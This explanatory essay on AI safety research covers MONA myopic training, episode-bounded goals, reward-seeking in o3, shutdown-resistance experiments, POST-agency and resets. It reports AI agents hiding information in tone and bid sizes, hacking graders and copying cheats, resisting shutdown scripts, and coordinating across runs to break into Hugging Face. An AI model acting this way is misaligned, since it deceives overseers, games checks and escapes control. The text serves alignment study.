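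A fourth experiment didn't show whether MONA would stop several agents from building up an advantage together. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this by rewarding them for one auction at a time. The ordinary agents tried collusion, including signals hidden in the size of their bids, but they settled on honest competition, as the MONA agents did.

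### When approval depends on results

An overseer could give more accurate approval by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a separate copy of the model that received no further training, and used the result of that copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, and the copy responded to the tone without having been taught a code. Hacking returned even though the agent still looked only one step ahead.

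A governor who wants to rule through a relative needs the relative to cooperate. The loan agent needed only a decision-maker whose reactions it could learn to influence. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on how it turns out. They rank the ways of giving approval from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Effect on hacking |
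|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Safest, but limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts whether it will help, without seeing what the agent does next | Still quite safe; the main experiments used this |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and rate the action highly |
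| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack by accident |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Prevents only hacks that the simulation can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Prevents nothing, because this is ordinary training |

A prediction market could lead the overseer to approve actions without knowing why they are promising, which is surprising because better forecasts would seem to improve approval. In the loan task, a shrewd trader might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score for the summary, and the overseer would then approve it.

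### Hacks that take one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that an agent can complete in a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote honest tests and then a program that just listed the expected answer to each one. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. MONA doesn't prevent flattery either, because a flattering reply earns its reward immediately.

Lindner defends MONA by arguing that hacks of this kind are easier to catch. An agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, it can also reach situations that people don't understand, where they have little choice but to trust the score.

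This argument depends on what counts as a step, which might be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website, or an entire program. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. That limit, like a cap on the length of a run, tightens as agents become more capable. The researchers concede that a system far more capable than people might need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short.

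An agent might also exploit the overseer's mistaken expectations. Filan raises an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves because the finished book sounds appealing, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan, although the agent looks only one step ahead. MONA's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives. The protection therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge where a step is leading.

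### Whether to use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised better monitoring first. MONA would also stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer couldn't appreciate. They give the example of a move in 2016 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

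Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because training an agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. Suppose an agent that is learning to make money starts emailing malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If developers use the scanner's warnings as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless compressing the file looked useful to the overseer. They expected MONA to become more favorable compared with ordinary training once people could no longer rely on detecting or correcting hacks, especially if models became able to copy themselves.

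Heath (2026) re-examined the camera game in an independent follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In Google DeepMind's released data, agents blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. This confirms the published result but isn't a new test of it, because Heath did not repeat those training runs in full.

In new experiments, Heath replaced the game's nearly perfect overseer with a more realistic one. The original overseer's approval came from a calculation of the best honest way to play. For the new one, Heath trained one simple program to recognise intended behaviour and another to recognise hacking, and used the difference between their estimates as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the original overseer.

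Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and Heath tried most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task properly or to exploit its overseer's mistakes. Until someone runs that experiment, the strongest evidence for MONA in the camera game comes from runs with an overseer that already knew the right way to play.

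## Does training in short episodes produce short-sighted goals?

MONA and the sealed room restrict what training rewards, but a trained model may still develop goals that extend further into the future. For example, an agent might be trained to handle complaints for a phone company, with each day as one episode and a score at midnight for the complaints it resolved that day. After months of this training, its goal might be to get a high score that day, or to resolve complaints in general, including next year's. It would do the same work on an ordinary day with either goal, so nobody could tell from watching it which one it had.

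### Goals that outlast the episode

*Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes within-episode goals, which concern only what happens before the training episode ends, from beyond-episode goals, such as a wish about next year's complaints. The distinction matters most when a model has picked up a goal that its developers would reject. If that goal covers only the current episode, the model gains nothing by behaving well now to have more freedom later. If the goal extends further, the model may score well in training so that developers leave its goals alone and deploy it, which would let it gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer, and gave a personal estimate of about 25 percent that ordinary training methods would produce one, once models are capable of scheming.

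An episode here is the period over which training pushes the model to care about results, which may differ from what engineers call an episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. A model that writes a program and then checks its own work goes through two episodes if each part earns its own reward. Many separate runs can form one episode if they share a reward.

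Developers also have a reason to make this period longer, which is that it would teach the agent to plan better. They could score an hour of the agent's work immediately and then revise the score a month later, when they know which customers have left. The run would still last an hour, but training would reward the agent for influencing events over the whole month. Capping the length of a run therefore doesn't by itself limit how far ahead training encourages the agent to plan.

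If the score really is final at midnight, training should push against some beyond-episode goals. Suppose the agent spends part of each day writing a manual that will help it the next day, and so resolves 45 complaints instead of 50. Its score falls, and training weakens whatever led it to write the manual. Carlsmith notes that developers can also look for such behaviour deliberately, by setting up situations where the model could give up reward within the episode to gain something after it, and penalising it for doing so.

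But training can correct a goal only when the goal changes what the model does. Resolving complaints well today usually serves next year's customers too, so a model whose goal extends beyond the episode may lose no reward. A model that knows it is in training may also recognise a test designed to reveal such a goal, and pass it to protect the goal. These tests are therefore more useful early in training, before the model understands its situation.

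### Where a longer horizon could come from

A model might acquire long-term goals by imitating people, since language models learn from text written by people who save for retirement and plan careers. If a user asks a model to run the complaints desk as an ambitious manager would, it may adopt the manager's ten-year plan as well as the tone. Training in one-day episodes would remove the plan only if following it lowered the daily score.

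Training may also favour simple goals, and "resolve complaints" is simpler than "resolve complaints before midnight tonight". This argument is hard to assess because nobody knows whether adding a deadline makes a model's representation of a goal more complex. A short-sighted goal such as "get a high score now" may be just as simple as a goal with no deadline.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that a longer horizon could even raise the reward for the present episode. Suppose the agent has come to care only about billing complaints, perhaps because they were common early in training. If it cares only about today, it ignores broken phones and scores 30 out of 50. If it cares about billing complaints for years to come, it may resolve everything today and score 50, so that training doesn't change its goal. Training would then favour the longer horizon even though it rewards only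 today's work.

Training could also reach a score of 50 by correcting the goal so that the agent cares about every complaint. It may take whichever route requires the smaller change to the weights. Training usually works through small improvements, and caring slightly more about next year brings no extra reward until the agent also works out that it should protect its goal. That makes Hubinger's route less likely in a model that cannot yet reason about its own training.

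Other people can give a short-sighted agent a reason to affect the future without changing its goals. A customer might offer to withdraw ten complaints today if the agent first arranges a refund that will arrive next week. The agent cares only about the ten complaints, but it has a reason to make sure the refund arrives.

### Does short-sighted training change what it rewards?

An immediate reward can also depend on a forecast of distant results. If a supervisor rates a new feature by how many customers it will bring in next year, the agent may learn to make the same forecast and choose features accordingly. Ngo, whose propaganda book example appeared in the discussion of MONA, concludes that short-sighted training may not reduce power-seeking at all. To train a useful agent, the supervisor must approve of actions to the extent that they help reach valuable outcomes, and gaining money or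 computing power often helps.

The supervisor could refuse to approve of unauthorised power. Ngo replies that the designer of an ordinary reward could penalise it too, if the designer were as able to notice it as the supervisor. On this view, short-sighted training merely moves the planning from the agent to the supervisor.

One critic objected that an agent might manipulate its supervisor into giving high ratings without seeking power more generally. After some argument, the critic realised that Ngo was criticising a method of training, while the objection concerned an agent whose own reasoning was short-sighted. Ngo agreed to draw this distinction earlier in the essay.

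The MONA experiments bear on Ngo's condition that both designers notice equally well. In the loan task, MONA kept the agent from hiding nationality in its summaries, although the overseer never had to recognise the trick. Ngo's objection is therefore stronger for kinds of power that a supervisor can see are useful, such as a larger budget, than for tricks the supervisor doesn't understand.

### Short-sighted agents that cooperate across time

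Even an agent that reasons only about its present reward may act as though it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode but takes away 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. Holding back would mean giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model does when it behaves well in training.

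But the agent may consider what its predecessor did. Yesterday's agent faced the same button and reasoned the same way, so today's agent might treat its own choice as evidence of yesterday's. If it holds back, its predecessor probably did too, sparing it the 10-point loss. Holding back then looks 9 points better than pressing. This reasoning is called superrationality. An agent that counts only what its action can cause would still press, because its choice can't change what happened yesterday.

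Uncertainty can have the same effect without any reasoning about predecessors. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. If an agent doesn't know which episode it is in, and gives a probability p to being past that point, pressing is worth

1 − 10p

This is negative when p is above 10 percent, so an agent that cares only about itself holds back. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed may behave well in both because of what it expects to happen in one of them.

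*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests designing agents with a "dumb decision theory", so that they would never cooperate with copies of themselves or doubt where they are. One difficulty is that agents who cooperate would do better in some situations, which gives a capable agent a reason to change how it makes decisions.

A later commenter on the essay thinks that common training methods already discourage such cooperation. These methods reinforce each action according to the reward that follows it, so an agent that makes a sacrifice for another episode loses reward, if training includes such situations. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure where they are, and about long chains of reasoning in which long-term values may prevail. The protection could also fail if developers select whole models by their results over many episodes.

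### Learners that acted across episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested that last possibility on small learning programs. Their example was a system that recommends articles and is scored on predicting what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were not there, and warn that changing the training method can reveal it.

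One of their tests works much like the button. The learner can take an action that raises its present reward and lowers its next one, and the training procedure rewards it only for the present. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains several learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The numbers from the button example show why this matters:

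| | Always presses | Never presses |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the choice within one episode | 1 | 0 |
| Total over ten episodes | 10 − 90 = −80 | 0 |

The inner training optimises reward within each episode, which favours pressing, but the outer loop compares total reward across episodes and keeps the learners that never press. In the experiments, adding such a loop sometimes produced learners that gave up immediate reward for later reward, both in tests like this one and in simulated recommendation.

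The same behaviour also appeared in some learners without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. These estimates can be misleading when the learner repeats one action for a long time. If it keeps pressing, it records −9 almost every time, which is 1 point for the current press minus the 10-point penalty for the previous one. If it keeps holding back, it records 0. Pressing then looks worse, even though it always adds a point to the present reward.

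These learners were far simpler than a language model and needed no idea of the future to behave this way. They had acquired habits that paid off over several episodes, which is different from wanting something to happen next year. Still, the experiments show that rewarding only the present doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A company runs its own outer loop if it tries several versions of a model for a month and keeps the one that retains the most customers. This selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the experiments, because the company chooses among only a few versions.

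### What reinforcement learning does to current models

More recent experiments have tested whether large models learn to pursue the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

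To test this, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
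|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading the invented documents, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. That effect doesn't explain why the gap between the copies grew. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training.

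vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The o3 result may therefore depend on how a company trains its model, and one run can't show how common it is.

The variety of tasks in training may explain the difference. Suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, it is reinforced at most 10 times. A habit of asking what the grader wants might help with every kind, so it could be reinforced up to 10,000 times in both cases. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

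Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This leaves open how far ahead an AI would plan. Wanting a high score on the present task would help in every environment, but so would planning to score well now and pursue something else later.

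Redwood Research gives a reason to expect training to produce models that want high reward rather than schemers. A schemer has to work out that high reward serves its later goal before it seeks reward, while a model that simply wants reward can skip that reasoning. If the extra reasoning never improves reward during training, it may fade or never develop.

### Telling a short horizon from a long one

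The o3 results can't show which kind of goal a model has. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Either kind of model might break its promise 87 percent of the time. The difference matters for oversight. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the same group says the strongest case for expecting reward-seeking to make correction harder is the model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something later.

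A better test of how far ahead a model's goals extend would make present reward conflict with later influence. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" in which developers tell a model the truth and give it real control over its own training inside an isolated system. The model can work out that misbehaving might stop them from releasing it. A model that cares only about the present episode should set its reward to the maximum anyway, while a schemer should decline because it wants to be released.

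The test works only if the model trusts the offer. Some models already recognise simpler tests. Højmark and colleagues report a case where a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Asking a model to choose between $100 today and $150 next year would be even less informative, because the model could copy a typical human answer without having that preference when it acts.

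Training against failures on honest tests could make matters worse. The model might learn to disbelieve the offer, or training might select for what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, which will give up present reward to keep shaping how the AI behaves. Its long-term goal could be harder to notice than the short-sighted fault developers were trying to remove.

A goal confined to the episode can also be harmful. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular attack, but that the agents arrived at it by pursuing a high score. If that is right, they needed no goal beyond the episode, because they could expect breaking in to help with their current task.

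How much a reward-seeking agent might do therefore depends partly on how long it thinks its episode lasts. Redwood Research thinks an agent rewarded after one small programming job probably couldn't take lasting control from people before the reward arrives. An agent that treats months of work inside a company as a single episode has far more time to gain power and use it. Outside training, the agent may have to guess when an episode ends, because there may be no reward to mark the end.

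Developers could try to instil a goal even shorter than the episode. An agent that cares only about the reward credited to its present action would have little chance of seizing control, since one action is rarely enough. But many language models receive a single reward at the end of a run, and training credits it to every action in the run. An agent that cares only about its present action's reward then behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. Redwood Research suggests separating the two kinds of agent with MONA, which gives each step its own approval. The essay offers this as only limited reassurance, since actions that each serve their own reward might still combine into a takeover that increases the reward for each of them.

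## Do end dates and resets stop power from carrying over between runs?

An agent that cares about something beyond its current run can get around a time limit in two ways. It can try to keep running past the limit, as some presidents try to stay in office, or it can leave something useful for a later run, as Philippine political families pass a seat to a relative.

### Would an agent accept its end date?

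Operators can have a separate program stop an agent after two hours, and they need the agent's cooperation only if it can interfere with that program. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, of thirteen language models that could interfere with their own shutdown. Each model solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that using the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

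OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time after a clearer instruction that shutdown took priority over the current task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

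Critics doubt that the models were trying to survive. Thorstad reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to shut down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the models. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist when told it would be replaced, so confusion over conflicting instructions seems a better explanation. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that gets around a shutdown script to finish its work is hard to stop whatever its reason.

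Thorstad adds that continuing to work did no harm in this test, and that an agent with any concern for people's wishes should respond differently when continuing might do harm. A request to stop suggests that people have noticed a danger. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something off the pavement but drops it when told to. The argument fits an emergency better than a routine time limit, since a scheduled stop gives the agent no reason to think that continuing would hurt anyone.

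Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger experiment that included routine stops. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and observed how a model responded. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests.

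With the signature check available, models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6 percent on command-line tasks. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the check. They also hid fake shutdown requests, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files and data it had to read. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

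| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

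A model that readily stops for its operator may also stop for an attacker if it can't check who is asking, so some of the apparent resistance was sensible caution. On the command-line tasks, 39 percent of the responses that failed to comply called the request suspicious, though few of these models used the signature check. Other models confirmed that the request was genuine but kept working, often to finish the task.

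One request closely resembled a time limit. It warned that the agent had used 95 percent of its budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and ordered it to stop. Without the signature check, models ignored this request more than any other, in 21 percent of the programming tests and 31 percent of the command-line tests. Kimi K3 treated one such warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Most models that failed to stop in these runs continued with the task without openly refusing, so an operator who looked only for refusals would have missed these failures.

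These tests measured willingness to stop, and none offered the model any lasting power. The totals also overstate how serious some of the failures were, because 18.5 percent of the failures in the developer sessions came from models that agreed to stop but chose the response meant for postponing.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one two-hour life to another, but it has no preference between any two-hour life and any three-hour life. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference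 if it chooses at random.

A POST agent would keep choosing at random between two and three hours however much either run improved, whereas an agent that was exactly indifferent in the ordinary sense would pick three as soon as the longer run offered one more dollar. Thornley compares the POST agent to a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though the customer would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

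Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely each length is when it compares its options. Suppose an agent can either leave its shutdown alone or interfere with it and lose 1 point.

| | Points if the run ends early | Points if it ends late | Chance that it ends late | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves shutdown alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
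| Interferes | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An ordinary agent interferes with the shutdown because that makes a late ending more likely, and a late ending is worth more. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each ending. Interfering lowers its score from 10 to 9 if the ending is early and from 20 to 19 if it is late, so it does not interfere.

The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require the agent's other goals to be good. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips would still accept shutdown if it satisfied these conditions. The length of a run is also easier to measure than obedience. Training that aims directly at obedience has to teach the agent to distinguish resisting shutdown by manipulating its user from avoiding it by doing excellent work.

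Developers train such an agent by having it repeat the same task, rewarding it less for choosing the same run length again, and keeping it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. In a simplified version with two rounds, a run scores 1 point, or half a point if it is the same length as the previous one. An agent that always picks the long run gets 1.5 points. An agent that picks at random averages 1.75, and it can't do better by alternating because it doesn't know what it chose before.

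Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in simple grid games, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. In unfamiliar games, the trained agents varied how long they played and collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. Researchers have also tried the method on two small language models, using written choices in which one option delayed shutdown but lowered the score at every length. Training cut the average probability of choosing that option from 62 to 30 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The drop is clear, but an operator could not yet rely on the method, and choosing from a written list is much simpler than acting with real tools.

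Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes good opportunities. If a short run would collect 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average, when it could have had 100. The loss arises only where the agent can change how long it runs, so it matters less if operators fix the length.

Others worry that an agent with such gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

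An agent that is neutral about shutdown could still gain power. If extra computers would help it in both short and long runs, it still has a reason to take them. It might also start other agents that continue after it stops. Exact copies would be neutral too, and building a different kind of agent would normally require new training, which people would be more likely to notice. But even a neutral copy could take control of the computers after the original agent stops.

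### What a second run is worth

In the earlier example, an agent earned 1 point per step, or 3 after spending 10 steps gaining power, so a single run of 15 steps paid the same either way. If the agent also cares about a second run of 15 steps, and its power lasts until then, gaining power first earns

3 × (30 − 10) = 60

points over the two runs, compared with 30 for doing the task throughout.

A reset can remove this incentive even if power sometimes survives it. With runs of 12 steps, an agent that gains power gives up 6 points in the first run and earns 24 extra points in the second if the power survives. Gaining power is therefore worthwhile only if the power has more than a 6/24, or one in four, chance of surviving the reset.

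| Chance that power survives the reset | Total if the agent gains power first | Total if it does the task throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 24 |
| 25% | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 24 |
| 100% | 42 | 24 |

Agents that run side by side can get around the cap even if every reset works. Suppose ten copies have 12 steps each, normally earn one point per step, and care about their combined score. One copy spends 10 steps gaining power and then shares it, so that all ten earn triple for the last two steps. That copy earns only 6 points, but the other nine earn 16 each, and the total rises from 120 to 150. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this, because it could earn 12 points by working normally.

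Power can survive in several places, and clearing one of them leaves the others intact.

| What may remain after a run | How a later run could benefit | What operators would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | It has the same tendencies and may think of the same plan | Install a model with different training |
| Saved notes | It can read instructions or continue an unfinished plan | Delete them, or check them before passing them on |
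| Changed files | An altered program may go on running or give extra access | Restore a copy made before the run |
| Accounts and passwords | It can enter systems that the earlier run broke into | Cancel them, including any the agent created |
| Money | It can pay for computers or for people's help | Move it beyond the agent's reach |
| Other running agents | They can continue the work and brief the newcomer | Stop them too, or cut off contact |

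### Work that outlived its run

OpenAI's agents provided a large real example in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the fullest account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each one to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

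Erasing the agents' messages did not stop new agents from leaving more. Agents had already used the same kind of service as a message board in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which wiped the old messages. New agents began running late on 7 July, and by the next afternoon some of them were leaving messages. They still had a shared place to write, and many probably had the same weights as their predecessors.

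The agent that started the main board also had a successor, a new agent that arrived about ten hours later with the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent sent the successor its notes and unfinished projects. The successor referred to the older agent as its predecessor and went on to organise the work of hundreds of other agents. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the successor.

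The board also preserved information when technical faults reset agents' environments. A reset could return an agent's memory to an earlier state, but it did not delete messages the agent had already posted. Some agents seem to have kept backup copies of their notes on the board for this reason.

Agents near the end of their budgets were especially useful to the group. Finding out how the test scored answers required risky experiments, some of which could ruin an agent's own chance of passing, so organisers looked for volunteers with little time left. Some volunteers arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had finished. Like Barro's official in a last term, these agents had little to lose, and the cap on each agent's run did not stop them from using that freedom to help other agents.

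This behaviour seems to conflict with Meinke's view that the attack required no goal beyond the current episode, because an agent that wanted only its own high score would gain nothing from informing others after it had stopped. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose by helping. One researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been helping colleagues out of habit, without any long-term aim. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer and 21 in helping or strengthening the group.

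Ending many runs at once disrupted the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and all eleven of the main organisers it identified were gone by then. Activity dropped sharply, although loss of interest may explain part of the decline, because the attack had produced little that helped the agents deceive the scorer. The board remained, and a later group of agents found it and adopted a method the first group had developed for proving who had written a message.

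METR used AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that its AI readers made mistakes and may have exaggerated how organised the group was. The test was also unusual. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. The incident shows that agents can carry work from one run to another, but not how often they would do so in ordinary jobs.

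### Copying without a plan

Bad conduct can also spread between agents that have no common project. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report the problem if they could not finish. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

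Vaid then tested how much of this effect lasted. Each test began with a new problem and an empty record. Either the same agent continued in the same conversation, or a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

| | First agent had seen an accepted cheat | First agent had seen an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation continues | 70% cheated | 32% cheated |
| Fresh agent with notes | 39% cheated | 32% cheated |

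Clearing the conversation removed most of the difference. This is encouraging evidence for resets, though an agent that wanted to influence its successor might write very different notes. Notes are also riskier when the next run faces the same problem. In another experiment, 72 of 84 agents copied a working cheat that the record presented as their own earlier attempt.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The models' weights did not change during the runs.

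The agents in Vaid's networks copied what they saw, while the OpenAI agents assigned jobs, handed over projects and asked one another to make sacrifices. Agents with shared training can behave similarly even without contact, because copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas. METR found that two OpenAI agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. Agents also understood very terse messages from strangers, perhaps because both were instances of the same or similar models.

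Researchers can tell copying from shared training by cutting off contact between agents and seeing whether the behaviour continues. In large teams whose members saw only an empty record, 2 of 314 agents cheated, so contact explains most of the spread in the networks. But when Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work, so keeping them apart would not have helped. Using another model might have helped, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

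### What a reset has to include

Operators have to start each run from a copy of the files made before any agent began work. They can't rely on the departing agent to list what it changed, and that agent must not have access to the software that performs the reset. Some OpenAI agents gained administrator access to the shared service they were using, and an agent with such access could interfere with a reset that depended on the service.

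Some notes are worth keeping, since a new run would otherwise repeat work. Marking a bad solution as rejected isn't enough, because about a third of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, though an AI reviewer had rejected that cheat in nearly every case. It would be safer to give the next run only work that passed checks the agent could not see. Vaid recommends hidden tests before a system accepts any work, but has not tested whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

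Agents that run at the same time need separate places to write, including in services that nobody intended for communication. If they have to share one, operators should limit the group's total work and end all its runs at the same time. If a hundred agents each run for two hours but start a minute apart, every agent but the last can pass its notes to one that is still running.

Even a thorough reset of this kind doesn't change the model's weights. If developers train the next model on records of earlier runs, that model may learn behavior from them, and Vaid calls it an open question whether an accepted cheat would then do lasting harm. Resetting the agent's computer also can't undo what a run has done in the outside world, such as persuading a customer to sign a contract or sending a stolen password to a stranger.

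## What do time limits cost in useful work?

A thorough reset deletes knowledge that the next run could have used, and a cap on running time stops some jobs before they finish. The size of the loss depends on how long the jobs are and whether people can divide them into pieces that a fresh agent can take over.

### How long agents work now

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's "time horizon" is usually the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The term describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model runs or how far ahead its goals reach. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so one that runs for two hours might complete what would take a person a working day.

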